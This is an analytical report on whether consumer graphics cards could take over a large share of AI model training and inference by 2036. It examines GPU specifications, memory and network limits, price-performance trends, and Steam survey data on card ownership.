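# Consumer graphics cards and where large AI models can be trained and run

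## The claim, and the measures needed to test it

A graphics card is a circuit board that draws the images on a computer's screen. It has its own memory and its own processor, called a graphics processing unit (GPU). Drawing a scene in a game means repeating one small calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few complex ones. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need the same kind of repeated calculation because they multiply and add long lists of numbers. That is why researchers started using gaming cards in the late 2000s, and why NVIDIA, the leading maker of those cards, now also supplies most of the chips in AI data centres.

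A large language model is a neural network that processes and generates text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training sets these numbers by repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the parameters stay fixed and the computer produces one token after another. Some developers keep their parameters secret, while others publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model with published parameters, called an "open-weight" model, at home.

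Companies train nearly all large models in data centres, and run most of them there too. Some engineers and companies think this could change. In its strongest form, their argument is that a large share of the world's AI computing could move to people's own graphics cards by about 2036, given software that lets the cards work together over the internet and some way of paying their owners. Their reasons are that a top gaming card now does about a hundred times as many operations per second as the first cards to reach a trillion per second did in 2008, and that millions of people own powerful cards that sit idle for most of the day.

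That argument treats three claims as one, though they place very different demands on the hardware. The first is that a single card can run a strong model for its owner without a network. The second is that pooled cards can serve models, with many strangers' machines jointly answering requests, perhaps for a model too big for any one of them. The third and boldest is that pooled cards can train models, including ones that compete with the best. The first claim does not imply the other two. Every gamer could run a capable assistant at home while a handful of companies trained all the models, and gamers would still depend on what those companies chose to publish.

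### Where the idea came from

In May 2008 NVIDIA described its new GeForce GTX 280 as delivering nearly a teraflop, or a trillion arithmetic operations per second. In June AMD (2008) announced the Radeon HD 4850 as the first graphics card to reach a full teraflop, at a suggested price of $199. Graphics cards had also just become much easier to use for work other than graphics. Until 2007 programmers had to express such work as drawing operations. That year NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming language for general computation on its GPUs.

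AI researchers quickly adopted consumer graphics cards. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained a network of 100 million parameters on one GTX 280 in about a day, a job that took an ordinary processor several weeks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, also used a GTX 280 and set a record on a standard test of reading handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35%. Their best network had 12 million parameters and took 114.5 hours to train. They had considered spreading the work over a cluster of computers, but described this as hard because of the delays in communication between machines.

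Predictions about what such cards would do for AI followed almost at once. In May 2009 J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on the future of AI, argued in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* that they put a machine with the processing power of a human brain "within reach of a hobbyist". He put that power at about 10^13.5 operations per second, or 32 teraflops, an estimate based on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. At Hall's price of roughly $500 for two teraflops, the hardware would cost about $8,000. That December Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, estimated that a PC with two high-end cards reached about 10^13 operations per second. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back human-level AI and that the main question was finding the right algorithms.

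Hall and Legg were both writing about a single desktop machine, and Hall was roughly right about the hardware. The GeForce RTX 3090, which NVIDIA released in 2020, is rated at 35.6 teraflops, above Hall's threshold. No human-level machine came with it, and the AI models that followed were trained in very large runs in data centres. Still, the one-machine view has serious defenders. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then the top card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. The estimate assumes that somebody already knows how to build such an AI and has spent years making it efficient, and it covers running the system, not training it.

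### The advocates' case today

The ambition to pool cards for training comes mostly from companies building the networks to do it. Two of them, Gensyn and Pluralis, have set out the argument at length, Pluralis in an essay by Alexander Long. Both would profit if the argument is right, so their concessions deserve as much attention as their promises.

Gensyn's *GPT@home*, from about 2024, argues that training the best models has become so expensive that only a few companies can do it, which concentrates control of the technology and slows everybody else's research. It also says that laptops and gaming cards often beat data-centre cards on performance per dollar. Earlier projects that pooled home computers for science relied on volunteers who paid for their own electricity, which limited the projects' size. Gensyn would instead pay people in a digital currency, as Bitcoin pays those who maintain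 its ledger. With training methods that need less communication, the network could draw on "all of the world's compute". Gensyn concedes that the decentralised methods of the time were mostly limited to models of one to two billion parameters, which it puts a few orders of magnitude below GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, goes further, arguing that assembling the most computing power matters far more than keeping training costs down. In Long's view, customers will choose the best model, so any extra cost of training on scattered machines will be spread over heavy use. Long also points to Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long concludes that a network that pays its members can outgrow any company and, if bigger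 models continue to be better, will produce the best ones.

The argument relies mostly on the comparison with Bitcoin, which is weaker than it looks. Bitcoin's power use doesn't measure how much useful computing its machines could do for AI. As Long acknowledges, mining involves none of the arithmetic on decimal numbers that neural networks need, and most Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing but mine. Mining is also perfectly divisible, since each machine guesses by itself and never has to wait for another. Ethereum, a rival currency, is a closer precedent because its network ran on several million GPUs at its peak, by Gensyn's count, but those cards didn't have to exchange much data either. Both currencies show that payment can lead people to supply an enormous amount of hardware, but not who those people will be. Miners who could earn money this way bought machines in bulk and put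 them where electricity was cheap. Long lists the same option, siting computers beside landfill-gas plants, among the advantages of decentralised training. A network that grew this way might well be independent of the big AI companies and still include few gamers.

### What a teraflop figure measures

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A card's teraflop rating is the number of these operations, in trillions, that it could do each second if every arithmetic unit were busy at every tick of the clock. AMD's card of 2008 had 800 units, each able to do a multiplication and an addition per tick, and its clock ticked 625 million times a second, so its rating was 2 × 800 × 625 million, or one teraflop. Real work falls well short of this maximum. According to Gensyn, Meta's training of Llama 405B, on 16,000 H100s in a purpose-built cluster,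 reached 38 to 43% of it.

The rating also means little until one knows the precision, the number of bits that store each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Fewer bits make for simpler circuits and less data to move, so the same chip gets through many more operations. NVIDIA gives these peak ratings for the GeForce RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025:

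| How the card does the arithmetic | Teraflops |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 104.8 |
| 16-bit numbers, running totals kept in 32 bits | 209.5 |
| 16-bit numbers, running totals kept in 16 bits | 419 |
| 4-bit numbers | 1,676 |
| 4-bit numbers, skipping zeros in a specially prepared model | 3,352 |

One card, then, has five ratings, and the largest is 32 times the smallest. The hundredfold gain since 2008 compares the card's 32-bit rating with that of the first teraflop cards. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists an AI performance figure of 3,352. Comparing that figure with an older card's 8-bit rating shows a large gain, but most of it comes from the change of units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* calculates that, like for like, the RTX 5090 is 27% faster than its predecessor, the RTX 4090. The same mistake was possible when the first teraflop cards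 appeared, since the GTX 280 managed 933 billion operations per second at 32 bits but only 78 billion at 64.

The relevant rating depends on whether a model is being trained or run. Training makes many tiny adjustments that low-precision numbers round away, so developers have usually trained at 16 or 8 bits. Finished models can run at much lower precision. On one image-generating model running on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA (2025) measured more than double the speed and half the memory use at 4 bits, with quality the company called comparable. The bottom half of the table can therefore fairly support claims about running models, but generally not claims about training them.

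Ratings allow a rough estimate of how long a job would take if arithmetic were the only limit. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations. An RTX 5090 working at 40% of its rated 209.5 teraflops would finish in about seventeen days. Training a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would take the same card about 13,600 years, or a million such cards about five days.

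That last figure, which explains the idea's appeal, is realistic only if each of the million cards has enough memory for the model and none has to wait for the others.

### Memory, bandwidth and links

In 2009, Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a single graphics card took about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic took 0.5% of that time, and moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card's took the rest. To reduce these transfers, they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training, which is still the usual practice. The size of the card's own memory, its VRAM, is therefore the first limit on what the card can do.

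The memory a model needs for inference is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model of 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so it can't hold the model at either precision. At 3 bits the model would take up about 26 gigabytes and fit, with some loss of quality. Training needs far more memory, because for each parameter the card must also store the adjustment it is about to make and a record of past adjustments. This typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results, so 32 gigabytes can hold a model of two billion parameters at most. According to Gensyn, GPT-4 took up more than 10 terabytes in training, which would fill over 300 cards of this size.

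Once a model fits in a card's memory, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it runs. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter from memory once. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes per second, and a model of 32 billion parameters at 4 bits occupies 16 gigabytes, so the card can produce at most 112 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could handle more than 3,000, even at the 16-bit rating, so they are idle about 97% of the time. Data centres get round this by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves the whole group. A person using the card alone at home can't do this, so much of its rated arithmetic capacity goes unused.

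The links between machines matter only when cards work together, and they affect serving and training differently. For serving, the main problem is delay. Suppose ten home computers each hold a tenth of a large model's layers. To produce a token, each computer passes a small packet of intermediate results to the next. The packet is tens of kilobytes, which even a modest connection carries in a few milliseconds, but it has to visit all ten computers in order before work on the next token can begin. If every hop across the internet takes 30 milliseconds, the hops add 0.3 seconds per token, however fast the cards are.

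For training, the measure that matters is the volume of data the machines exchange. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the text, and sends its adjustments to the others after each step. In Gensyn's example, a model of one billion parameters at 16 bits produces two gigabytes per step. The transfer takes at least 16 seconds at one gigabit per second. It takes 80 seconds at the 200 megabits per second that Long treats as typical of the internet, and about a thirtieth of a second at the 500 gigabits per second that Long gives for a data centre. Long describes the gap as a factor of 100 to 1,000, but these two speeds differ by a factor of 2,500.

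The RTX 5090 is unevenly matched with the H100, the data-centre chip that others are usually compared with. The H100 figures here come from Gensyn and Long.

| | RTX 5090 at home | H100 in a data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 209.5 | about 990 | 0.21 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,792 | 3,300 | 0.54 |
| Link to other machines (gigabits per second) | 0.2 | 500 | 0.0004 |

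For a single user running a model that fits in its memory, the gaming card is about half as useful as an H100. It loses most of that usefulness in a pool of cards that must exchange data at every step.

### What "reshape" would have to mean

To test the claim that gaming cards will "reshape" AI, we need a measure of reshaping. The natural one is the share of the world's AI computing done on privately owned cards. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. By 16-bit arithmetic, an RTX 5090, the best gaming card, counts for about a fifth of an H100, so the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have in 2024 equal some 1.7 million RTX 5090s. Hardly anyone would say the industry had been reshaped if private cards did 1% of the world's AI computing in 2036, but nearly everyone would if they did 25%.

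Card ownership is a poor measure of that share. A card used only for games adds nothing to it, and one used to answer its owner's questions for twenty minutes a day adds very little. The measure should multiply the number of cards by the hours they spend on AI work and by how fully that work uses them. A warehouse of gaming cards for rent should not count as private, since it is a data centre with cheaper parts.

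Home inference could remain a small share of all computing and still free many people from paying an AI company. A better test for a single card is therefore how many months the best model it can run lags behind the best model anywhere in quality. For pooled serving, the equivalent measure is the share of all tokens that pooled networks produce for paying or regular users.

Pooled training needs more care, because parameter count can be a misleading measure when a network starts a huge model and trains it on very little text. It is better to compare the total number of operations in the run with that of the largest data-centre run of the same year. The type of machine also matters. Gensyn points out that many of the methods for training over slow links came from the large AI laboratories, which want to join up several data centres. A run that connects H100s in three cities is decentralised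 only in the sense that its machines are in different places. Evidence for the claim about gaming cards has to come from runs in which gaming cards, on ordinary home connections, did a substantial part of the arithmetic.

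## How fast graphics cards have improved, from specifications and prices

Top graphics cards have become much faster since 2008, but also much more expensive, so a forecast for home AI needs a growth rate for computing power per dollar. Researchers have published two such rates, a doubling every 2.5 years (16 times as much in a decade) and a doubling every 1.7 years (more than 50 times). The faster rate is based entirely on data-centre chips, so it's a poor guide to what gamers will be able to buy.

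### Two growth rates for two kinds of chip

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, produced the slower estimate. It merged two datasets, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs released before 2006, which were not yet built for general computation. That left 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, the latest released in 2021. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

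Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years over the period, though the rate differed between groups of cards. The 57 models that offered the best value in the month they appeared improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. The 26 models that AI researchers commonly used seemed to improve faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the group is small and the uncertainty interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI also suspected that researchers had bought better cards as their budgets grew. The data don't fit "Huang's law", a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

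The faster rate is from Epoch AI, which calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, still gave this figure in November 2026. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. It measured performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 1,000 teraflops at 16 bits scores the same as one that does 2,000 at 8 bits.

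The two rates differ partly because they cover different chips. The older sample is mostly ordinary graphics cards, while the newer one has 24 AI chips and no gaming cards. Differences in precision also contribute. The older study's 32-bit ratings leave out tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA began adding them to its chips in 2017, and they now do most of the arithmetic in AI. The newer measure includes them. It also seems to use the 4-bit speed of the GB300, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2025, which is especially strong at that precision. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 has 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but at 16 bits the advantage would be only about 1.5 times.

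Much of the remaining difference comes from weighting. The older study counts every card equally, however few people bought it, while the newer one weights each chip by the money spent on it, so its average jumps when buyers change chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter in the three years, as its price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000. Most of the growth came when customers switched to the GB300 and the related GB200, which together accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar grew just 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled every year after that. Three years of data with one large switch between chips in the middle are weak evidence for a trend that has to last until 2036.

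Even among studies of AI chips, estimates vary a good deal with the choice of sample. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put the growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only NVIDIA's data-centre line and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year. They argue that earlier studies gave too much weight to chips few people use and either treated tensor cores separately or missed them. They also reject Huang's law, because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They found that prices had doubled about every five years, so their 62% growth in speed works out to very roughly 40% a year per dollar.

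### Memory has grown more slowly

Memory size and bandwidth, the usual limits on a model running at home, have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips released since 2010, memory size and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, while 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Among 1,948 ordinary GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, memory size doubled every 3.0 years and bandwidth every 3.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that both doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years on NVIDIA's data-centre chips.

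Engineers call the widening gap between computing speed and memory speed the memory wall. The GeForce GTX 280 of 2008 could do about seven 32-bit operations in the time it took to read one byte from its memory, while the RTX 5090 can do 58. A program has to do about eight times as much work on each byte to keep the newer card busy, and a chatbot answering one person does too little work per byte for that.

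Data-centre chips have partly avoided the problem by using a different kind of memory. Since 2016, NVIDIA has built many of them with high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the processor. This memory is expensive, and gaming cards still use cheaper graphics memory.

### The cards themselves

The table lists the leading gaming cards from 2008 to the newest on sale, followed by two data-centre chips. The 16-bit column gives dense speed, which is the chip's speed when it does every multiplication, including those by zero. The technical figures for the three RTX cards come from NVIDIA, and those for the H100 come mostly from Epoch AI. The other figures are the makers' published ratings and launch prices, except for the prices of the data-centre chips, which are estimates. The H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the GB300 price is the one implied by Epoch AI's performance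 figures.

| Card and year | 32-bit teraflops | Dense 16-bit teraflops | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) | Price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 280 (2008) | 0.93 | – | 1 | 142 | 236 | 649 |
| GeForce GTX 1080 (2016) | 8.9 | – | 8 | 320 | 180 | 599 |
| GeForce RTX 3090 (2020) | 35.6 | 71 | 24 | 936 | 350 | 1,499 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 (2022) | 82.6 | 165 | 24 | 1,008 | 450 | 1,599 |
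| Radeon RX 7900 XTX (2022) | 61 | 123 | 24 | 960 | 355 | 999 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | 104.8 | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 | 1,999 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT (2025) | 48.7 | 195 | 16 | 640 | 304 | 599 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 | 80 | 3,300 | 700 | 26,000 |
| GB300 (2025) | about 80 | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,400 | about 42,000 |

Speed per dollar has risen much less than the hundredfold gain in speed. AMD's first one-teraflop card cost $199. The RTX 5090 is 105 times as fast, but The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* reported a launch price of $1,999, so a dollar buys only about ten times as much speed. That comparison is a little unfair, since AMD's card was not the most expensive of its day. Against the GTX 280, which was NVIDIA's top card, the gain is 112 times in speed and 36 times in speed per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, speed per dollar doubled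 about every 2.9 years, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI found for the best-value cards.

Recent progress has been uneven. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, NVIDIA moved production from a Samsung process to a more advanced one at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The number of transistors rose from 28 billion to 76 billion on a slightly smaller chip, and the card became 2.3 times as fast for $100 more. NVIDIA also made the next card, the RTX 5090, on that TSMC process. Its 27% gain in speed came from a chip with 23% more area and 28% more power, and NVIDIA charged 25% more for the card. Arithmetic speed per dollar therefore barely changed in more than two years, but memory bandwidth rose by 78% because the card uses a newer type of memory and a wider connection to it.

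On Epoch AI's newer measure, operations times bits, performance per dollar at launch prices rose by a factor of 2.2 between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, which launched a little over four years later. That's about 20% a year, or 25% after inflation, roughly half the rate for data-centre chips. Two cards are weak evidence, but the result fits the older study's slower figure for the best cards and doesn't support applying the 49% rate to gaming cards.

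Such comparisons depend heavily on the precision, as AMD's cards show. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best 32-bit speed per dollar of any chip. At 4 bits, however, the RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar. AMD has since stepped back from the top of the market, and its best card of 2025 has 16 gigabytes of memory, down from 24 on the 7900 XTX.

At launch prices, a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 gaming card buys about 2.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on an H100, and 1.8 times as much as one spent on a GB300. It also buys about seven times as much bandwidth as it would with the H100, and nearly five times as much as with the GB300. Gensyn's claim that gaming cards often offer better performance per dollar is therefore true for a buyer who pays the official price and already owns a computer to put the card in. Per watt, however,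 the H100 does nearly four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the RTX 5090, and the GB300 does nearly five times as much.

### How makers keep the two lines apart

Gaming cards offer a lot for the money, but NVIDIA has good reason to keep AI companies from filling their data centres with them, because it would lose sales of chips that cost more than ten times as much. Its gaming cards differ from its professional ones in several ways that matter little for games but a lot for AI.

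Memory size is the most important specification. The processor in the RTX 5090 has sixteen memory controllers, and NVIDIA connects each to two gigabytes, for a total of 32. It also sells the same processor in a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes because it uses denser memory chips on both sides of the board. That card launched at more than $8,000, about $6,000 more than the RTX 5090. The extra memory costs far less than that to make, so most of the difference comes from what professional customers will pay. NVIDIA has been technically able to make a gaming card with 96 gigabytes since 2025 but has chosen not to sell one.

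The makers also leave fast links between cards out of their consumer models. An H100 exchanges data with other H100s at 900 gigabytes per second through NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. The RTX 3090 had a slower version of NVLink, but NVIDIA dropped it from the RTX 4090 and has not brought it back. Two RTX 5090s in one computer communicate through PCI Express, the standard slot for expansion cards, at about a seventh of the H100's speed. This is a drawback for enthusiasts who want to put four or eight cards in one machine. It makes little difference to a pool of cards in different homes, because a typical home internet connection is thousands of times slower than PCI Express.

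The least visible restriction is on the tensor cores. Multiplying two matrices means adding up many products, and the running total needs more precision than the numbers being multiplied, or small contributions are lost to rounding. Training is especially sensitive to this, so developers normally keep the totals in 32 bits. Doing so halves the RTX 5090's speed at 16 and 8 bits, the precisions people use for training, but does not slow NVIDIA's workstation cards with the same generation of circuits. At 4 bits, the precision best suited to running finished models, NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at its full 1,676 teraflops with 32-bit totals.

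Memory limits that a company sets for commercial reasons can disappear quickly, for instance if a competitor offers more memory at the same price. AMD or Intel could do that, and both would have a motive, since they sell far fewer AI chips than NVIDIA. So far neither has sold a gaming card with more than 32 gigabytes.

### What the trends imply for 2036

The table below projects what a card costing about $2,000 in today's money would offer in ten years, based on the RTX 5090 and the published rates of improvement. The third row uses the recent pace of improvement in NVIDIA's top gaming cards.

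| Quantity | Assumed growth | Multiple after ten years | Card of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | doubles every 2.5 years | 16 | 3,350 teraflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 49% a year | 54 | 11,300 teraflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 25% a year | 9 | 1,950 teraflops |
| Memory | doubles every 4 years | 5.7 | 181 gigabytes |
| Bandwidth | doubles every 4 years | 5.7 | 10,100 gigabytes per second |

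In the first case, a gamer in 2036 would own something close to a GB300 of 2025, with slightly more arithmetic and bandwidth and about a third less memory. Its 181 gigabytes could hold a model of about 360 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the RTX 5090 can hold 64 billion at most. The RTX 5090 takes about 1/56 of a second to read all of its memory, and a 2036 card would take just as long if memory size and bandwidth grow together. A model that fills the newer card would therefore produce text at the same speed as one that fills the RTX 5090 today, unless it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

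Even speedups this large would not make it practical to train the largest models on a single card. A model of one billion parameters that takes an RTX 5090 about seventeen days to train would take one day at 16 times the speed, but a model of 400 billion parameters would still take 850 years, or 250 years at 54 times the speed. The larger model also would not fit in memory, because training takes 16 bytes per parameter and 181 gigabytes is therefore enough for only about 11 billion parameters.

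The memory figure is probably too high. In 2016, NVIDIA's best GeForce card, the GTX 1080, had 8 gigabytes, and its Titan X, a $1,200 card for enthusiasts, had 12. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, 4 times as much as the GTX 1080 and 2.7 times as much as the Titan X. Doubling every four years would have produced 5.7 times as much. If memory grows at the same rate over the next decade, the top gaming card of 2036 will have between 85 and 128 gigabytes. Growth has been even slower recently, with a rise of only a third since the RTX 3090 in 2020, and at that pace the 2036 card would have about 62 gigabytes. Bandwidth has kept up with the trend better than memory, and the RTX 5090 has 5.6 times as much as the GTX 1080.

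Neither NVIDIA nor AMD has confirmed when its next generation of cards will arrive. On 1 December 2026, leakers were still split between late 2027 and 2028 for NVIDIA's cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, had reported the later date in September and linked it to the company's focus on data centres. AMD's cards may come slightly sooner. In June, Nasir (2026) reported in *AMD's RDNA 5 gaming GPUs are coming late next year* that card manufacturers expected them in the second half of 2027, though some thought early 2028. A leaker quoted by Harper (2026) in *Sorry Radeon Fans, AMD May Hold RDNA 5 Until Late 2027* agreed with the earlier date. None of these rumours points to a new flagship before the second half of 2027.

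A delay that long affects the extrapolation. NVIDIA's last three top cards came out a little over two years apart. If the gap is now about three years, there will be three or perhaps four new generations by the end of 2036. To reach 16 times today's speed in three generations, each would have to be 2.5 times as fast as the one before, at the same price after inflation. The RTX 4090 came near that with a much better manufacturing process, but the RTX 5090 fell far short. More power can't make up much of the difference either. The RTX 5090 draws 575 watts, and an ordinary American household circuit supplies at most about 1,800 watts for the whole computer and anything else on the circuit.

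The best gaming card on sale may even get worse for a while. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* describes reports that NVIDIA has stopped making the RTX 5090 to build more professional and data-centre products, and that a 24-gigabyte version of the cheaper RTX 5080 could replace it. The new gaming flagship would then have no more memory than the 2020 flagship.

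The share of AI computing in private hands depends less on how fast gaming cards improve than on how fast they improve relative to data-centre chips. Gaming cards offer 1.8 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the GB300. If the published rates held for ten years, 49% a year for AI chips and a doubling every 2.5 years for gaming cards, gaming cards would offer about half as much per dollar as AI chips. But the 49% rate is unlikely to last that long, and longer records don't clearly show AI chips improving faster. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years for both AI chips and ordinary GPUs. In its study of 470 GPU models, performance per dollar grew faster for cards used in AI research, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both comparisons use 32-bit ratings, which leave out tensor cores, so they don't settle whether AI chips are improving faster.

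### What list prices and peak ratings leave out

All these calculations use official or typical prices, but people often pay a different price. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, found an RTX 5090 listed in the United States at more than $6,200. At that price, it offers less 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than an H100. Data-centre prices are also uncertain because buyers negotiate them privately, so Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

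The purchase price is also only part of the cost. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a widely used chart based on Epoch AI's data, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as do the studies above. An RTX 5090 running at full power all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $750 at 15 cents each. An H100 would use about $195 of electricity to do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic, before cooling. Over four years, the difference exceeds the RTX 5090's launch price. This matters much more for a network that keeps millions of cards busy than for a gamer who asks a model a few questions a day.

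Programs also fall short of peak ratings by widely varying amounts. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, AI training typically uses 20% to 70% of the peak, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide the work among chips. Two cards with the same rating can therefore differ severalfold in practice. Ratings for single chips also leave out improvements in the way data centres connect them. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares hardware for inference by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Gaming cards in separate homes don't benefit from better links between chips, so peak ratings overstate how well they compare with data-centre chips.

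## Who owns capable cards, from surveys and sales records

Very few gamers own an RTX 5090. *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (The FPS Review, 2026) reports that the card was in 0.41% of the computers surveyed by Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The most common card on Steam in summer 2026 was the GeForce RTX 3060, a mid-range model from 2021 with 12 gigabytes of memory and about an eighth of the RTX 5090's speed in 16-bit calculations. Any estimate of what gamers could contribute to AI therefore has to start with ordinary cards like the RTX 3060.

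### How Valve counts graphics cards

Valve publishes the results of its Steam Hardware Survey every month. Steam asks randomly selected users to take part and, if they agree, records their processor, graphics card, memory and operating system. Valve (2010) described the survey as anonymous, with no link between the data and a user's account. The published tables give the percentage of participating computers that have each component, but not the number of participants or a margin of error.

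Most PC gamers use Steam (Judd, 2026, *Steam Hardware Survey*), so the Steam survey's tables are the best public evidence of what gamers own. Random selection makes the invited users fairly representative, but it can't correct for differences in who accepts the invitation.

In November 2026, the most common card was the RTX 5070, a 12-gigabyte card from 2025, at 3.68% of systems, just ahead of the RTX 3060 at 3.57%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Judd gives the makers' shares as 72.3% for NVIDIA, 19.2% for AMD and 8% for Intel, which includes the basic graphics circuits built into many processors. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's share of separate graphics chips alone is closer to 90%.

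Ownership is spread thinly over many graphics card models. TweakTown lists the 30 most common cards of July 2026, which together account for 59% of systems. Five of them are GTX cards, which have no tensor cores, and another five are laptop chips.

### Errors in the survey

In February 2026 the RTX 5070's share in Steam's hardware survey jumped from 2.87% to 9.42%. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 leaps to top of the Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) called the figure implausible, noting that the card had been gaining less than half a point a month. If Steam has around 150 million users, a rise of 6.55 points would mean that nearly ten million people installed the card within a month, while all manufacturers together ship about twelve million desktop cards a quarter.

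The likely cause is a change in who answered the survey. *GeForce RTX 5070 is the world's most popular gaming GPU* (TweakTown, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's overall share rose to 84.7% in the same month while AMD's fell to 10.6%. TweakTown suspected a skewed sample, and TechPowerUp connects the jump to a surge in participants who use Simplified Chinese. The pattern returned in September, when the RTX 5070 gained 2.30 points to reach 5.86% (Schroth, *September Steam Survey*, 2026). It reversed in October.

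Writers disagreed about why the RTX 3060 then returned to first place. James (2026), in *Why is the NVIDIA RTX 3060 still the most popular GPU*, attributed it to the price and scarcity of newer cards. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributed it to a change in which regions took part in the survey. Lilly's explanation fits the reversal better, because the RTX 3060's share fell over the year, from 4.11% in January to 3.57% in November. High prices can explain why so many people still have the card, but not why its rank changed from month to month.

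The survey's figures for memory have bigger problems. In July 2026, 16 gigabytes became the most common size for the first time, at 25.9% of systems, up from 6.8% in August 2025. Another 25.3% had 8 gigabytes. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) put the share with 16 gigabytes or more at 36%. TechRadar inferred that such cards must have been selling well, but HotHardware thought the rise more likely came from a quirk in how Steam inspects computers, since older and cheaper cards dominate the survey.

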